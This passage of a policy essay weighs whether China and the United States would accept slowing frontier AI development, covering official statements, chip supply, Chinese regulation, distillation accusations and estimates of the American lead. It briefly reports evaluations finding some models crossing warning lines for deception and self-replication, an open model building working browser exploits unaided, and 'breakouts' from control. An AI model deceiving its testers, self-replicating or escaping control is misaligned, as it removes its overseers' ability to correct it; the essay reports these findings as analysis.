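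The essay also came at a bad time, a few days after American security agencies had accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious" distillation of American models. China's Commerce Ministry called the charge groundless and accused the United States of seeking a monopoly in AI. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute, quoted by ABC News, thinks Beijing's obvious question is what cooperation on frontier safety would look like while the United States restricts China's access to the computing power that frontier AI needs.

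The *Global Times* returned to the subject on 16 September with *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), which argues that American companies that want to slow down and American officials who refuse to are both part of one effort to hold China back. Ma Jihua, a telecoms analyst, told Qi that no company would really slow down, because "they all want others to slow down while they keep running". Li Yong, a trade researcher, called the talk of runaway AI a face-saving excuse for companies whose enormous investments had not given them an overwhelming edge.

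Ma's argument is Thompson's step 3 with the countries swapped. It is hard for any American to refute in words, because calling for restraint and refusing it both count as evidence of containment. Only something that visibly reduced the United States' lead could count against it.

### Scepticism or rejection?

*What Does China Think About an AI Slowdown?*, by Matt Sheehan and Zhuang of the Carnegie Endowment (2026), looks beyond the first week's headlines. It concludes that most of China's technology and policy community is sceptical about pacing but does not reject it, and that the reaction resembles the American one. Some sceptics doubt Amodei's motives, and others doubt that a slowdown is feasible.

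Their first piece of evidence is the content of the official attacks. The *Global Times* and *China Daily* accused Amodei of planning to hold China back with export controls and then use the time gained to write global rules without it. They also said that American companies exaggerate the Chinese threat to justify their spending and to burden smaller American competitors with regulation. They said little about pacing itself. Sheehan and Zhuang find this unsurprising, since the Chinese Communist Party will always respond to an attack on itself before responding to a policy proposal in the same essay.

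The timing supports the same conclusion. Chinese media gave some coverage to the employees' letter and to similar remarks that summer by Sam Altman of OpenAI and executives at Anthropic, but the government made no statement. Official hostility began only when Amodei combined pacing with tighter chip controls and a warning about the Party. This comparison is suggestive but imperfect, because Amodei's essay was more prominent than the earlier statements and appeared less than two weeks before Xi was due to meet Trump, when Beijing had more reason to respond to anything that might shape the agenda.

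Sheehan and Zhuang also read the wider business and technology press, where much of the coverage just reported what AI executives had said and described the different camps. Some influential members of China's AI policy community told them of growing concern about frontier risks and an interest in pacing as one possible response. This is the most important evidence in the article and also the hardest to check, because the speakers are anonymous and people who talk to American researchers may be unusually open to cooperation. Sheehan and Zhuang say that the wider community is in no way embracing pacing.

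### What the experts believe

A few prominent Chinese scientists have warned that AI could be catastrophic. Zeng Yi, who directs a centre for AI ethics and governance at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, told the UN Security Council in 2023 that AI carried a risk of human extinction in both the short and the long term. He also signed that year's open letter calling for a pause in giant AI experiments. In April 2026, on a panel with Senator Bernie Sanders, he said that nobody had a practical way to keep superintelligence safe enough to rule out catastrophe. Andrew Yao, one of China's most eminent computer scientists, warned in June 2025 that sufficiently intelligent models would deceive people, and he called for attention to "existential risks".

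The policy scholar Xue Lan helps to lead China's AI safety institute, as do the other two men. In its memo, MIRI credits all three with concern about the deadly potential of superhuman AI. But it quotes Xue only as saying that existing international agreements on AI are "fragmented and not as effective as they should be", which he could say without believing that AI might kill people.

Brian Tse, who runs the safety research group Concordia AI, told Reuters that Chinese and American experts largely agree on the risks but differ in how they frame and rank them. The ranking could matter a great deal for decisions about how fast to develop AI, because experts can agree that a danger exists while some expect it in one year and others in twenty.

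Kyle Chan (2026), in *China is scared of AI, but not in the way US*, an essay for *The New York Times*, argues that the US and China differ mainly on timing. Chinese companies are also working on recursive self-improvement, but they have less computing power and are progressing more slowly, so they think take-off, the point at which AI development starts to escape human control, is far away. Policymakers seem to agree. They concentrate on securing supply chains and spreading AI through the economy, and they worry most about political and social risks, such as chatbots that say the wrong thing about Tiananmen Square or content that sets off unrest. Chinese companies are, if anything, trying to go faster, and Chan asks why they or policymakers would agree to a slowdown if they do not think a crisis is close.

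If scarce computing power is part of why Chinese developers think take-off is distant, tighter chip controls may lengthen the American lead but also make the danger seem even more remote to the people whose cooperation Amodei wants. The effect would be weaker if Chinese officials judged the danger by American systems instead of their own. Chan sees limited signs that they do. Chinese state media covered the Hugging Face attack widely, and a senior official at the internet regulator cited the American breakouts in a warning about "extreme loss of control".

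The preface to TC260's Framework 3.0 does not contradict Chan. It says that self-accelerating improvement has begun to appear, but does not say when that improvement might escape control.

Other members of the Chinese elite think AI is overrated. *PRC Elites Voice AI-Skepticism* (Fu, 2025) describes a growing number of sceptics in the media, universities and policy circles who doubt that AI will bring the expected economic gains and worry about jobs, wasted resources and safety. These sceptics are unlikely to believe that whoever wins the AI race wins everything. But they may not worry much about superintelligence either, so their doubts weaken the case for racing without creating a strong case for a treaty.

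### How much the words are worth

Game theorists call a statement "cheap talk" when the speaker gives up nothing by making it and isn't bound by it. Such a statement is informative only if a speaker with different intentions would have said something else. A Chinese government set on racing and one that wanted mutual restraint would both say that AI must stay under human control, so an American official cannot tell from Xi's call for human control which kind of government he is dealing with.

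In the same speech, Xi also addressed developing countries, offering them 5,000 places on AI training courses and seminars, and celebrated the launch of a Chinese-backed World AI Cooperation Organization. Xiaomeng Lu of the Eurasia Group, writing for DigiChina, sees a real change in how prominently Chinese leaders treat safety. But she points out that as Chinese models approach the frontier, leaders have more reason to show foreign customers that China shares their concerns. She leaves open whether the new language will lead to action.

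Hostile statements are also weak evidence of a government's intentions. The *Global Times* gave up nothing by attacking Amodei, and a government that privately wanted an agreement might still denounce the other side's opening terms before a summit. Anyone who dismisses Xi's speech as propaganda has the same reason to doubt the "Cold War" editorial.

The number of statements is also a poor guide, because many of them repeat one another. Guo's mild answer on 15 September reuses several phrases from Xi's speech. Framework 3.0 copies Xi's list of laws, monitoring, early warning and emergency response almost word for word, and its preface refers to the four questions he asked in Shanghai. This repetition shows that Xi's language has become the official line, which matters in a system where bureaucrats take their cues from the top, but not that three sets of officials independently reached the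 same view. The passages on recursive self-improvement and deception are more informative because they go beyond anything in Xi's speech.

MIRI's memo needs particular care because its purpose is to collect favourable statements. It quotes Xi on loss of control but omits his next point, about national security. It quotes Framework 3.0 on recursive self-improvement but omits the priority on innovation and the complaint about export controls. The July edition introduced Xi's words as a warning that AI could escape human control, which is stronger than what he said, and the October edition dropped that description. The memo is still useful because MIRI had every reason to include a Chinese official who endorsed slower development, and none of the government statements it collected does so.

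Statements by Chinese experts raise a different problem, because scholars in China work within political limits. After July 2026, a professor who talked about loss of control was repeating the president, which carries little risk. Yao's warning and Zeng's signature came earlier, so they are better evidence of what the two men think. Zeng probably took the greatest risk, since the letter he signed asked every laboratory to pause, including Chinese ones, while his government was promoting AI as an engine of growth. That he has kept his position suggests that the authorities tolerate his view, but not necessarily that they share it.

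The official statement most at odds with China's commercial interests may be TC260's warning about open-source models, which Chinese companies give away and which Xi praised in Shanghai. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China, also writing for DigiChina, sees these models as a rare chance for China to make other countries dependent on its technology. Yet TC260 says that users can remove or bypass their safety mechanisms, and that developers cannot repair every copy once a model is released. It also criticises closed models as opaque and hard to audit, so it is not rejecting open models in favour of closed ones. Still, a committee that cared only about China's commercial advantage would have had good reason to omit the warning.

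Openly expressing the private interest in pacing that Sheehan and Zhuang report would also be risky, now that state media have called the best-known version of the idea a plot against China. Anonymity removes most of that risk. A named official would be taking it by saying publicly that a Chinese company's model was dangerous, or that China would accept a slower pace if the United States did.

### Which kind of racing the words suggest

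The *Global Times* commentators give distrust as their reason for opposing a slowdown. They expect American companies to keep developing AI while China waits, and any rules to lock in the American lead. Doubts about whether pacing is feasible could reflect either distrust or a commitment problem. Very little of what Chinese officials have said resembles Trump's slogan that whoever wins AI wins. *China Daily* criticised Americans for seeing AI that way. But a state newspaper is unlikely to admit to sharing that view, so its criticism is only weak evidence that Chinese leaders reject it.

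Still, distrust is a complete explanation only if China would choose restraint once it trusted the United States, and no Chinese official has said that it would. If Chan is right, many policymakers do not yet want a slowdown, whether or not the United States would comply. An official who thinks take-off is distant may well put the danger of the next few years below about 8%, the level at which deadlock ended in the invented example of payoffs. If so, better verification would not make him want a slowdown.

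The public record is therefore consistent with a shallow deadlock over pacing, combined with strong distrust. The deadlock is shallow because it depends on an estimate of when the danger will arrive, and official descriptions of that danger have become more specific within a single year. An American negotiator would have to address both the deadlock and the distrust, and evidence about the danger would help only with the deadlock. A Chinese leader frightened by the Hugging Face attack could still believe that the American plan for dealing with the danger was to keep China behind.

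## What China is building and regulating

China's conduct is a better guide to its intentions than its statements, which are easy to make. If Beijing were racing to superintelligence, it would concentrate its best chips and researchers in a few projects, run by the state or hidden from view. If it mainly wanted economic growth, it would spread AI through factories, hospitals and government offices. If it feared losing control, it would make developers register and test their models, and would hold back any that failed. China does some of each, so the most useful evidence is what it does when these aims conflict.

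### Spreading AI through the economy

China's cabinet, the State Council (2025), issued the main official plan, "AI Plus", in August 2025. It covers science, industry, consumption, public welfare, government and international cooperation. The State Council wants the penetration rate of "new generation" smart devices and AI agents (programs that carry out tasks for a user) to exceed 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030.

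The plan's second target applies only to devices and agents, though many people, including Singer (2025) in *China Wants to Integrate AI Into 90 Percent of Its Economy*, describe it as a share of the whole economy. The plan doesn't say how officials will count these devices and agents. Its list of smart devices includes phones, cars and household appliances, so ordinary upgrades could meet much of the target.

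AI Plus never mentions AGI or superintelligence. It calls for new model architectures, better AI chips and very large computing clusters, all of which a racing state would also want. But most of it is about using AI, from crop breeding to elderly care.

Di Dongsheng, a professor at Renmin University who often talks to Chinese ministries, thinks this reflects a real difference in outlook. In *China's AI Strategy*, he writes that Americans pursue AI like Daoists seeking immortality, while the Chinese improve it like craftsmen, one trade at a time. He suspects the breakthrough Americans are seeking may never come. Yet he also wants China to win foreign markets for its AI with subsidies and diplomatic pressure, even at a loss. Like the sceptics Fu described, he gives officials little reason either to race to superintelligence or to slow down.

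Singer doubts that AI Plus will work, because venture funding for Chinese AI start-ups fell by nearly half in early 2025 and local governments are deep in debt. He blames investors' caution partly on Beijing's willingness to crush innovation for ideological purity.

### Money and chips

Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero, Stanford report shows* puts American private investment in AI at $285.9 billion in 2025, more than 20 times China's disclosed total, which was therefore below about $14 billion. According to the Stanford report, this probably understates Chinese spending, because much of the money comes through state-backed funds. One national AI fund, set up in January 2025, has 60 billion yuan, or roughly $8 billion. Large companies also spend from their own budgets, and Alibaba announced in February 2025 that it would spend 380 billion yuan, about $53 billion,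 on cloud and AI infrastructure over three years. Including these sums narrows the ratio considerably but leaves China well behind.

The shortage of chips is more severe. Since 2022, 72% of the world's new AI computing power has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, the research organisation Epoch AI's newsletter. One of China's largest AI data centres, Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, has the computing power of about 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips. Epoch AI estimates the site's cost at $6.4 billion and expects it to reach the equivalent of 141,000 H100s by early 2028 (*Huawei Horinger*).

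Huawei can't quickly make up the difference. Advanced AI chips need high-bandwidth memory, and Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much of it as Huawei to use in 2026. Nvidia also gets nearly three times as much computing power from each gigabyte, so the chips it can make have about 200 times as much total computing power as Huawei's. Epoch expects Nvidia's memory advantage to shrink to 11 times by 2028 but its advantage in computing power per gigabyte to grow to nine times, which would still leave it about 100 times ahead overall. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* similarly estimates that even if Huawei raised production a hundredfold by 2027, it would make less than half of what Nvidia makes.

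China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, and people often cite this as a reason it will win the AI race. Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research centre GovAI, argues that cheap power helps China run inefficient chips but cannot replace the advanced ones it lacks.

With so few chips, a state set on superintelligence would have to take them from other users, and there is little sign that Beijing has done so. China has more than 1,100 language models, and their makers are fighting a price war that may keep the industry unprofitable until 2030, according to the Bloomberg Intelligence analysis in Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%*. Outside researchers estimate Chinese capacity from satellite images and company statements, so they could miss a small secret project. But a project large enough to overtake the American companies would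 leave so few chips for other uses that AI Plus would visibly suffer.

### What the companies want

China's leading developers have more ambitious goals than those in AI Plus. DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai all name AGI as their goal. In September 2025, Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, called AGI only a starting point on the way to superintelligence. In their ambitions, these companies are more like OpenAI and Anthropic than like Di's craftsmen. If Beijing ever wanted to slow down, it would have to restrain them, just as Washington would have to restrain American companies.

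The shortage of chips also holds back the work on recursive self-improvement that Chan reported, because an AI system that designs experiments needs computing power to run them. Qian notes that the shortage already gives researchers in China less freedom to try new ideas. She also notes that DeepSeek had only a twentieth of Anthropic's staff at the end of 2025. A small staff gives a company more reason to automate its research.

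Some companies say they can manage without American hardware. The delivery company Meituan claims to have trained a model with a trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers that store what a model has learned) on 50,000 Chinese chips. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* considers whether that is technically plausible, and examines a leaked transcript in which DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, discusses Huawei's systems and his company's computing power. Even if Meituan's claim is true, a model's size is a weak indicator of how good it is.

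China's military AI is harder to interpret. Its 2019 defence white paper said that "intelligent" warfare was on the horizon, and AI Plus tells officials to improve their use of AI in "maintaining and shaping national security". Drones that fly themselves and software that picks out targets fit that description, and neither requires superintelligence, so a country could pursue both eagerly while accepting a limit on the largest training runs. But its armed forces would also use any general model it developed, which poses a problem for its rival.

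### The dispute over copying

On 8 September 2026, the FBI, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued a joint advisory accusing Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale. ExecutiveGov's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of China AI Distillation Campaigns* lists six: DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. The agencies say the companies have been extracting abilities from American models since at least late 2024. The companies allegedly hid the origin of their queries behind resellers called "transfer stations", bought premium subscriptions in bulk and got models to reveal hidden reasoning. In a passage quoted by CyberScoop, the agencies call distillation the core of the companies' strategy, "not merely a supplement". They also think the Chinese government probably knew about the distillation.

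Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson Mao Ning called the accusations unfounded the next day and credited China's progress to "high-level technological self-reliance and strength", according to AP's *China hits back at US claims of ‘malicious’ AI distillation*.

Outsiders can't easily settle the matter. CNN's *US claims Chinese AI firms are carrying out ‘industrial-scale’ theft* reports that Anthropic had earlier accused three Chinese companies of holding more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Mao's general denial does not answer that specific allegation. But Anthropic competes with these companies and campaigns for tighter controls on them, and a count of exchanges doesn't show how much of a finished model's ability came from copying. The agencies' belief that Beijing knew is also not evidence that it gave the orders.

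If the agencies are right, the companies are behaving like followers who want to stay close to the frontier cheaply. Bessent drew that conclusion on the day of the advisory, saying that the Chinese "distill our models and they can never get ahead of us". On the same day, he ruled out an American pause because China would not pause. The two remarks are hard to reconcile, because ChinaTalk's argument implies that companies following the American frontier would slow down if it did. They could still catch up to where the Americans had slowed and then continue with their own research. Dependence on copying therefore makes China less likely to exploit an American pause, but does not rule it out.

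### What the regulators test

Since August 2023, a company that offers generative AI to the Chinese public has had to register it with the Cyberspace Administration and pass a security assessment if the service could influence public opinion or mobilise people. TC260, the standards committee behind Framework 3.0, set out the test in 2024:

- The company writes at least 2,000 questions covering 31 risks, and the model must answer at least 90% of a sample acceptably.
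- The model must refuse at least 95% of the questions on a separate list of things it should not answer.
- It may refuse no more than 5% of a list of things it should answer, so a company can't pass by making its model refuse everything.

The 31 risks begin with incitement against the state and the socialist system, then cover discrimination, trade secrets, privacy and inaccurate answers. They do not include a model deceiving its testers or escaping human control.

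The requirement also applies only when a service is about to reach the public, so a company can train a model and use it internally without registering it. It therefore covers almost no recursive self-improvement, because a company would do that work in its own laboratory, perhaps months before releasing anything.

Still, Beijing can restrain its companies when it wants to. In *How China's AI diffusion plan could backfire*, Singer recounts that in 2025 it made them switch off AI functions nationwide during the four-day university entrance exam to prevent cheating. He adds that expert groups convened by TC260 are studying job losses, emotional dependence on AI companions, terrorists' use of open models and AI that helps novices make biological weapons. AI Plus calls for systems to monitor AI, warn of risks and respond to emergencies. It also tells officials to "optimize" registration and security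 assessment, which could mean making them stricter or quicker.

The most serious Chinese work on frontier risks has been voluntary. In July 2025, the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published a framework that sets "red lines" no model should cross and "yellow lines" that give early warning. The laboratory then tested leading Chinese and foreign models for seven dangers, including hacking, deception, self-replication and uncontrolled AI research. It found that no model had crossed a red line. Most had crossed the yellow line for persuasion, and some reasoning models had crossed it for deception or self-replication. For most models, the laboratory could not rule out that they had crossed the yellow line for biological and chemical risks. The tests cover the dangers that worry American safety researchers, but a bad result does not by itself stop a release.

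Z.ai has published the weights of GLM 5.3, the numbers needed to run and modify the model. In an offline test, Epoch's researchers gave it recent security patches for the Firefox browser. Without human help, it built working attacks on six versions without those patches, at a cost of about $1,000 each, Bogaart and colleagues report. A test of political content would not detect this ability, and Z.ai cannot recall copies of the model that people have already downloaded. A government whose main fear was losing control would probably have tested for this ability first.

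### How far behind China is

Estimates of the American lead in AI range from almost nothing to nine months. Epoch combines many tests into one index of general ability, while a study by the UK's AI Security Institute, reported in NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*, looked at cyber tasks. Business Today reports Stanford's figure, Mint reports Bloomberg Intelligence's, and Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports scores from the testing company Artificial Analysis.

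| Measure | What it compares | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2023 to December 2025 | Best Chinese and American models | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| Epoch AI, since January 2026 | Best open-weight and closed models | 4 months on average |
| UK AI Security Institute, 2026 (NDTV) | Leading Chinese open-weight models and closed frontier models | 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 in most of 2025 |
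| Stanford AI Index, March 2026 (Business Today) | Top American and Chinese models | 2.7% |
| Bloomberg Intelligence, October 2026 (Mint) | Top scores on the LiveBench test | 3%, down from 9% in May |
| Artificial Analysis, late November 2026 (Tom's Hardware) | Claude Fable 5.2 and Kimi K3.1 Pro | 65 points against 47 |

The gap between US and Chinese models looks smaller in percentages than in months, especially when scores are high. On LiveBench, DeepSeek's model scored 81.1 and Anthropic's 83.4. If a perfect score is 100, DeepSeek's model missed about 14% more points than Anthropic's. DeepSeek's model ranked sixth, with several others in the 3% gap between the two.

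The tests also measure different things. Earlier editions of the Stanford index took this comparison from a website where people vote for the better of two answers. A model can write answers that people like almost as much as its rival's while being much worse at long or difficult work. Distillation may make the comparison more misleading. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said in April that distillation produces models that only appear to match American ones. He had a political interest in saying so, but imitation could plausibly help more on familiar tests than on new problems.

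Even measurements in months depend on the method, because companies release models at intervals. Suppose an American company releases a model in January that scores 150 and another in July that scores 158, and a Chinese company releases one in October that scores 154. The Chinese lag is nine months if measured from the January model, which the Chinese model beats, and three months if measured from the July model, which it doesn't. A straight line between the two American scores reaches 154 in April, which makes the lag six months. The analyst scaling01 prefers this line-fitting method in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*.

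A single release can also change the result. Claude Fable 5.2, released on 9 November, raised the record on Epoch's index by five points, to 174. The average gap between open and closed models since January had been eight points.

The lead seems to have shrunk in the first part of 2026 and may have grown since. Mozilla put open-weight models three to six months behind in September. By late November, Tom's Hardware suggested the gap was up to nine months, citing stronger defences against distillation and American rules that made it harder for Chinese companies to rent chips abroad. But the nine-month figure is partly a projection, and Artificial Analysis had just changed its scoring in a way that slightly hurt Chinese models.

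A reasonable estimate for late 2026 is that Chinese models trail American ones by four to nine months. By Amodei's argument, that is also roughly the most that American companies could slow down on their own. All these measures compare released models, so a more advanced unreleased system in either country could change the estimate.

### Unable or unwilling?

A shortage of chips can easily look like deliberate restraint, because a country without enough chips trains fewer large models, looks for uses for the ones it has, and releases new ones late. Tom's Hardware reported that Z.ai delayed its releases in autumn 2026 because it could not get enough advanced chips, a delay that could be mistaken for caution. AI Plus is ambiguous in the same way, because a government that could not win at the frontier might well decide that spreading AI was what mattered.

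China's scarcity of chips would give a racing government more reason to concentrate them, yet Beijing has let them spread among many competing companies. This is good evidence against an all-out race to superintelligence, though Beijing may just be waiting to see which company deserves its support. A wave of mergers would not prove that it had decided to race, because the price war gives companies commercial reasons to combine.

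In September 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that China's Cyberspace Administration had told large technology companies to stop buying a chip that Nvidia made for the Chinese market. The order suggests that Beijing does not expect the contest to be over within a year or two. It is weaker evidence against rivalry, because a government that expected the contest to last decades might turn away foreign chips to build up its own chip industry.

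A large increase in China's supply of chips would be a better test of its aims. The Council on Foreign Relations estimates that three million of Nvidia's H200 chips, sold to China in 2026, would give it more computing power than it could produce for itself until 2028 or 2029. If Beijing put them all into one closed project, that would suggest it had held back earlier only because it lacked computing power. If most went to serving customers and running factories, that would suggest its real aim is economic growth. But Washington cannot run this test without giving up part of its lead, and as long as the chip controls work, outsiders cannot see what China would do without them.

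Beijing could show that it is willing to limit AI even if Chinese companies get no more chips. It could extend registration to models that companies use only internally, or require tests for hacking and deception before a developer publishes a model's weights. It could also hold back a finished model that had passed every political test and that its maker had enough chips to run. Each of these steps would burden Chinese companies, and a chip shortage would not explain any of them.

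## What the United States is doing and what the two governments have agreed

A Chinese official could ask whether the United States will race regardless, and US conduct would be better evidence than US speeches. President Trump's statements strongly suggest that it will, though they changed during the autumn of 2026.

On 13 September, Trump said that "whoever wins AI, wins". He accepted that AI needed some regulation but argued that winning would help to address its risks, according to AsiaOne's *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026). Someone who believes this would see no benefit in an agreement to slow down. On 24 September, just before his Washington summit with Xi, Trump said he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and named the Department of Justice as America's guardrail, according to Naharnet's *Trump says China, US both opposed to AI guardrails* (2026). Two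 days later, he compared fears about AI to hoaxes and said he would "rather not integrate" with China on the technology because "when you're leading, you don't open it up to each other", according to Al Jazeera's *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026).

Trump sounded more open to guardrails after Republicans lost both houses of Congress on 3 November. In an interview that CBS broadcast on 8 November, he said "I don't mind guardrails", provided they did not put the United States in "a deep second position" behind China, according to Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails* (2026). The interviewer, Ross Douthat, reminded him that some AI executives see a 10% chance of the technology destroying humanity. Trump replied that China would have it anyway and that the risk was manageable and less real than people said, according to Lautier's longer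 account, *Trump veut bien des garde-fous pour l'IA*.

These are two separate reasons for racing. If the risk is small, the United States may be in deadlock. If China will build the technology anyway, even a large risk may not change the decision. Trump also said that China had no guardrails of its own, which is wrong. China requires companies to register and test public AI services, although its rules do not limit how fast anyone develops AI. The mistake matters because better information about China could correct it, though no such information would change the mind of someone who simply wants to win.

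At the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump told leaders that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. According to Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*, he told Fox News after the summit that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", but that he would not accept rules that destroyed "trillions of dollars of value". At a press conference on 20 November, he announced that he and Xi would create "joint guardrails" because the technology "may be too super", and repeated that whoever wins, wins.

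These remarks are more consistent than they look. Someone can reject a global regulator and still make a deal with one rival. They can also welcome rules that impose little burden while rejecting any that threaten the American lead. On this reading, Trump would accept warnings, shared tests and perhaps light domestic rules, but not pacing.

Trump's statements are poor evidence of what China wants, because his account of Xi's position changed when his own did. In September he said that Beijing also wanted to leave AI alone, and in November he said that Xi also wanted regulation. Xi had already called for measures against loss of control in July.

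Domestic pressure may explain part of the change. An AP-NORC survey of 2,140 American adults in late September found that 64% thought AI was developing too quickly and 67% disapproved of Trump's handling of it, according to IBTimes UK's *Bill O'Reilly Says Trump Is 'Not Scared' of AI* (2026). A position he adopted under pressure could change again, but the pressure will probably increase when Democrats take control of Congress in January.

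### What American officials think they are racing for

Officials in Washington have meant different things by "race". Transformer reports that key Biden officials came to fear that the first country to build AGI would gain lasting dominance. That fear partly motivated the chip controls of October 2022. Several of Trump's advisers have doubted that AGI is close. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, called the idea "a distraction", and David Sacks, then the White House AI czar, defined victory as a world that runs on American technology instead of China's.

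If the United States is competing for market share, it would give up much less by accepting a cap on the most dangerous training runs than it would in a race for superintelligence. But officials who think AGI is distant also see little reason for a cap. Their position resembles that of the Chinese policymakers Chan described, so the deadlock between the two governments could be shallow, with neither seeing much need for a cap.

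### Companies that stopped without waiting for China

American companies have shown more restraint than their government. On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had paused part of its training for two weeks, and in late September it said it would pause training and most tool use by its most capable models. Anthropic said on 31 August that it had suspended some of its riskier training for several weeks. None of these pauses depended on China doing the same. However, the companies were responding to security failures, and pausing to repair their controls does not commit them to improving their models more slowly afterwards.

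Some people who promoted the race now sound worried about where it leads. Alexandr Wang, now Meta's chief AI officer, told Trump in 2025 that America must win "the AI War". According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, he wrote on 22 November 2026 that it was hard to imagine humanity controlling a superintelligence a thousand times smarter than people, and that researchers would have to leave the "default path". In the quoted passages, he did not say that anyone should slow down.

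The US government has mostly left safety to the companies. On 29 September, Trump and leading technology executives agreed on voluntary standards that include independent audits, IBTimes UK reports. Lautier notes that in December 2025 Trump had already told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. He told Douthat that he would "absolutely" work with Democrats on AI safety, but some of them want far more than he has offered. Representative Yassamin Ansari, for example, has called on Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence.

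### The chip rule of November 2026

On 16 November, three days before Trump met Xi, the Commerce Department tightened its controls to stop Chinese companies from renting time on advanced American AI chips in other countries' data centres. Exporters now need a licence to ship these chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil, but companies headquartered in the United States are exempt. The rule took effect on the day of the meeting, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*.

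The administration has not tried to cut China off completely from American AI chips. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said after the summit that Chinese buyers could still obtain Nvidia's H200, a second-tier chip, under licence, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). CNA reports that Trump suggested allowing sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in two or three years, once they were no longer the most advanced. He had also reportedly put off tougher limits, and said before the trip, "I don't think you want to insult China just before you get there."

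Trump's cabinet disagrees about selling chips to China. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick has favoured sales, while Bessent takes a harder line, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). Trump said he wanted to sell China only "older chips" and could accept selling none, but warned that China would then make its own.

The United States, like China, is not acting as if it were in an all-out race. A government that believed the winner would take everything would have no reason to sell its rival H200 chips. It is also not acting with restraint, because the administration has tried to slow China down without slowing American development.

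### How Beijing reads the American position

China's commerce ministry said it was strongly dissatisfied with the new rule and would take countermeasures if Washington pressed ahead. The Foreign Ministry called the rule a typical case of economic coercion, according to CNN. By late November, the American government had taken up the chip restrictions in Amodei's plan but not the pacing.

Even a fair mutual slowdown would prolong the American lead. If American models were six months ahead and both countries halved their rate of progress, China would need twelve months instead of six to reach today's American level. Tighter chip controls would make it even harder for China to catch up. An American who wants time for safety research may see this as an advantage, but a Chinese official could reasonably see it as a request to accept second place, especially when the American president says he intends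 to stay ahead.

American talk of winning has also weakened the position of people in China who want limits. The Trump administration's *AI Action Plan*, published in July 2025, opens by saying that the United States is in a race for "global dominance in AI". Transformer reports that a Chinese participant at a meeting in Shanghai that month said this line made it very hard for those in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. The remark comes from one unnamed person, but it fits with the *Global Times* later treating Amodei's essay as a plan for containment.

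Beijing regards some people in Washington as more hostile than others. Chinese officials blame divisions within the administration for the latest curbs and therefore want to preserve Xi's relationship with Trump, according to *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*, a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times. But Guo Shan of Hutong Research told CNA that China sees an internal fight in Washington and does not know whom it can talk to.

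The new Congress may make this worse. William Yang of the International Crisis Group expects Democrats to press for stricter controls on advanced chips. If other Democrats also succeed in slowing American AI development, Congress could enact both halves of Amodei's plan. American companies would then finally be restraining themselves, but Beijing would still see the chip controls as containment.

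### How large a lead would be enough

The case for using chip controls to widen the US lead is that a wider lead would make it safer for the United States to slow down. A country nine months ahead could spend six months on safety work and still be in front, while a country one month ahead could spare almost no time.

Qian doubts that the preparation would ever end. During a visit to Washington, several people told her that the United States should tighten its controls and would then feel more comfortable with pacing. She asked how large a lead would be enough, and nobody had a clear answer. She concluded from the policies that the implicit answer was "the larger, the better".

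In her view, no lead feels large enough because people look beyond the quality of each country's models and worry about China's engineers, electricity, data, commercial success, open models and speed in adopting AI. Someone who accepts that Chinese models are months behind can still fear that one of these advantages will let China catch up suddenly.

Qian thinks many of these fears rest on bad information, such as the belief that China has an advantage in data. She notes that Chinese makes up only about 1.1% of web content, so companies in both countries begin by training on much the same, mostly Western, internet. That early stage of training also matters less than it did. She cites an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that this stage will fall from 67% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined computing power in early 2024 to 7% by late 2026. Fears about talent are another example.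 Of 100 AI researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 still did in 2025.

If the United States leads by L months and insists on keeping a margin of m months, it can slow down alone by L − m months. Amodei's limit sets m at zero. With a six-month margin, a government could slow down by three months if it led by nine, but not at all if it led by four. Qian objects that m rises with L. If every extra month of lead makes Washington want another month of margin, chip controls never create any room to slow down.

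Trump's remarks support her. In September he argued against slowing down because, he said, the United States was leading "by a lot". In November he argued against it because he feared that regulation would leave the country a distant second. Bessent said "We must stay ahead" without giving a figure.

Still, Qian's account of what people in Washington think rests on a limited number of conversations, and it does not refute Amodei's reasoning. A government that really intended to slow down would be safer doing so with a larger lead. But Qian observes that one way to widen the lead is to push American AI forward, including through recursive self-improvement. That would bring on the danger the extra time was meant to address. Chip controls at least hold back China without speeding up American development.

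Washington could answer Qian by announcing in advance how large a lead it wants and how much it would slow down after reaching it. The government could easily abandon this plan, but others could see whether it kept raising its target, and Beijing would have some reason to think the chip controls had a purpose besides keeping China behind.

### The record of talks

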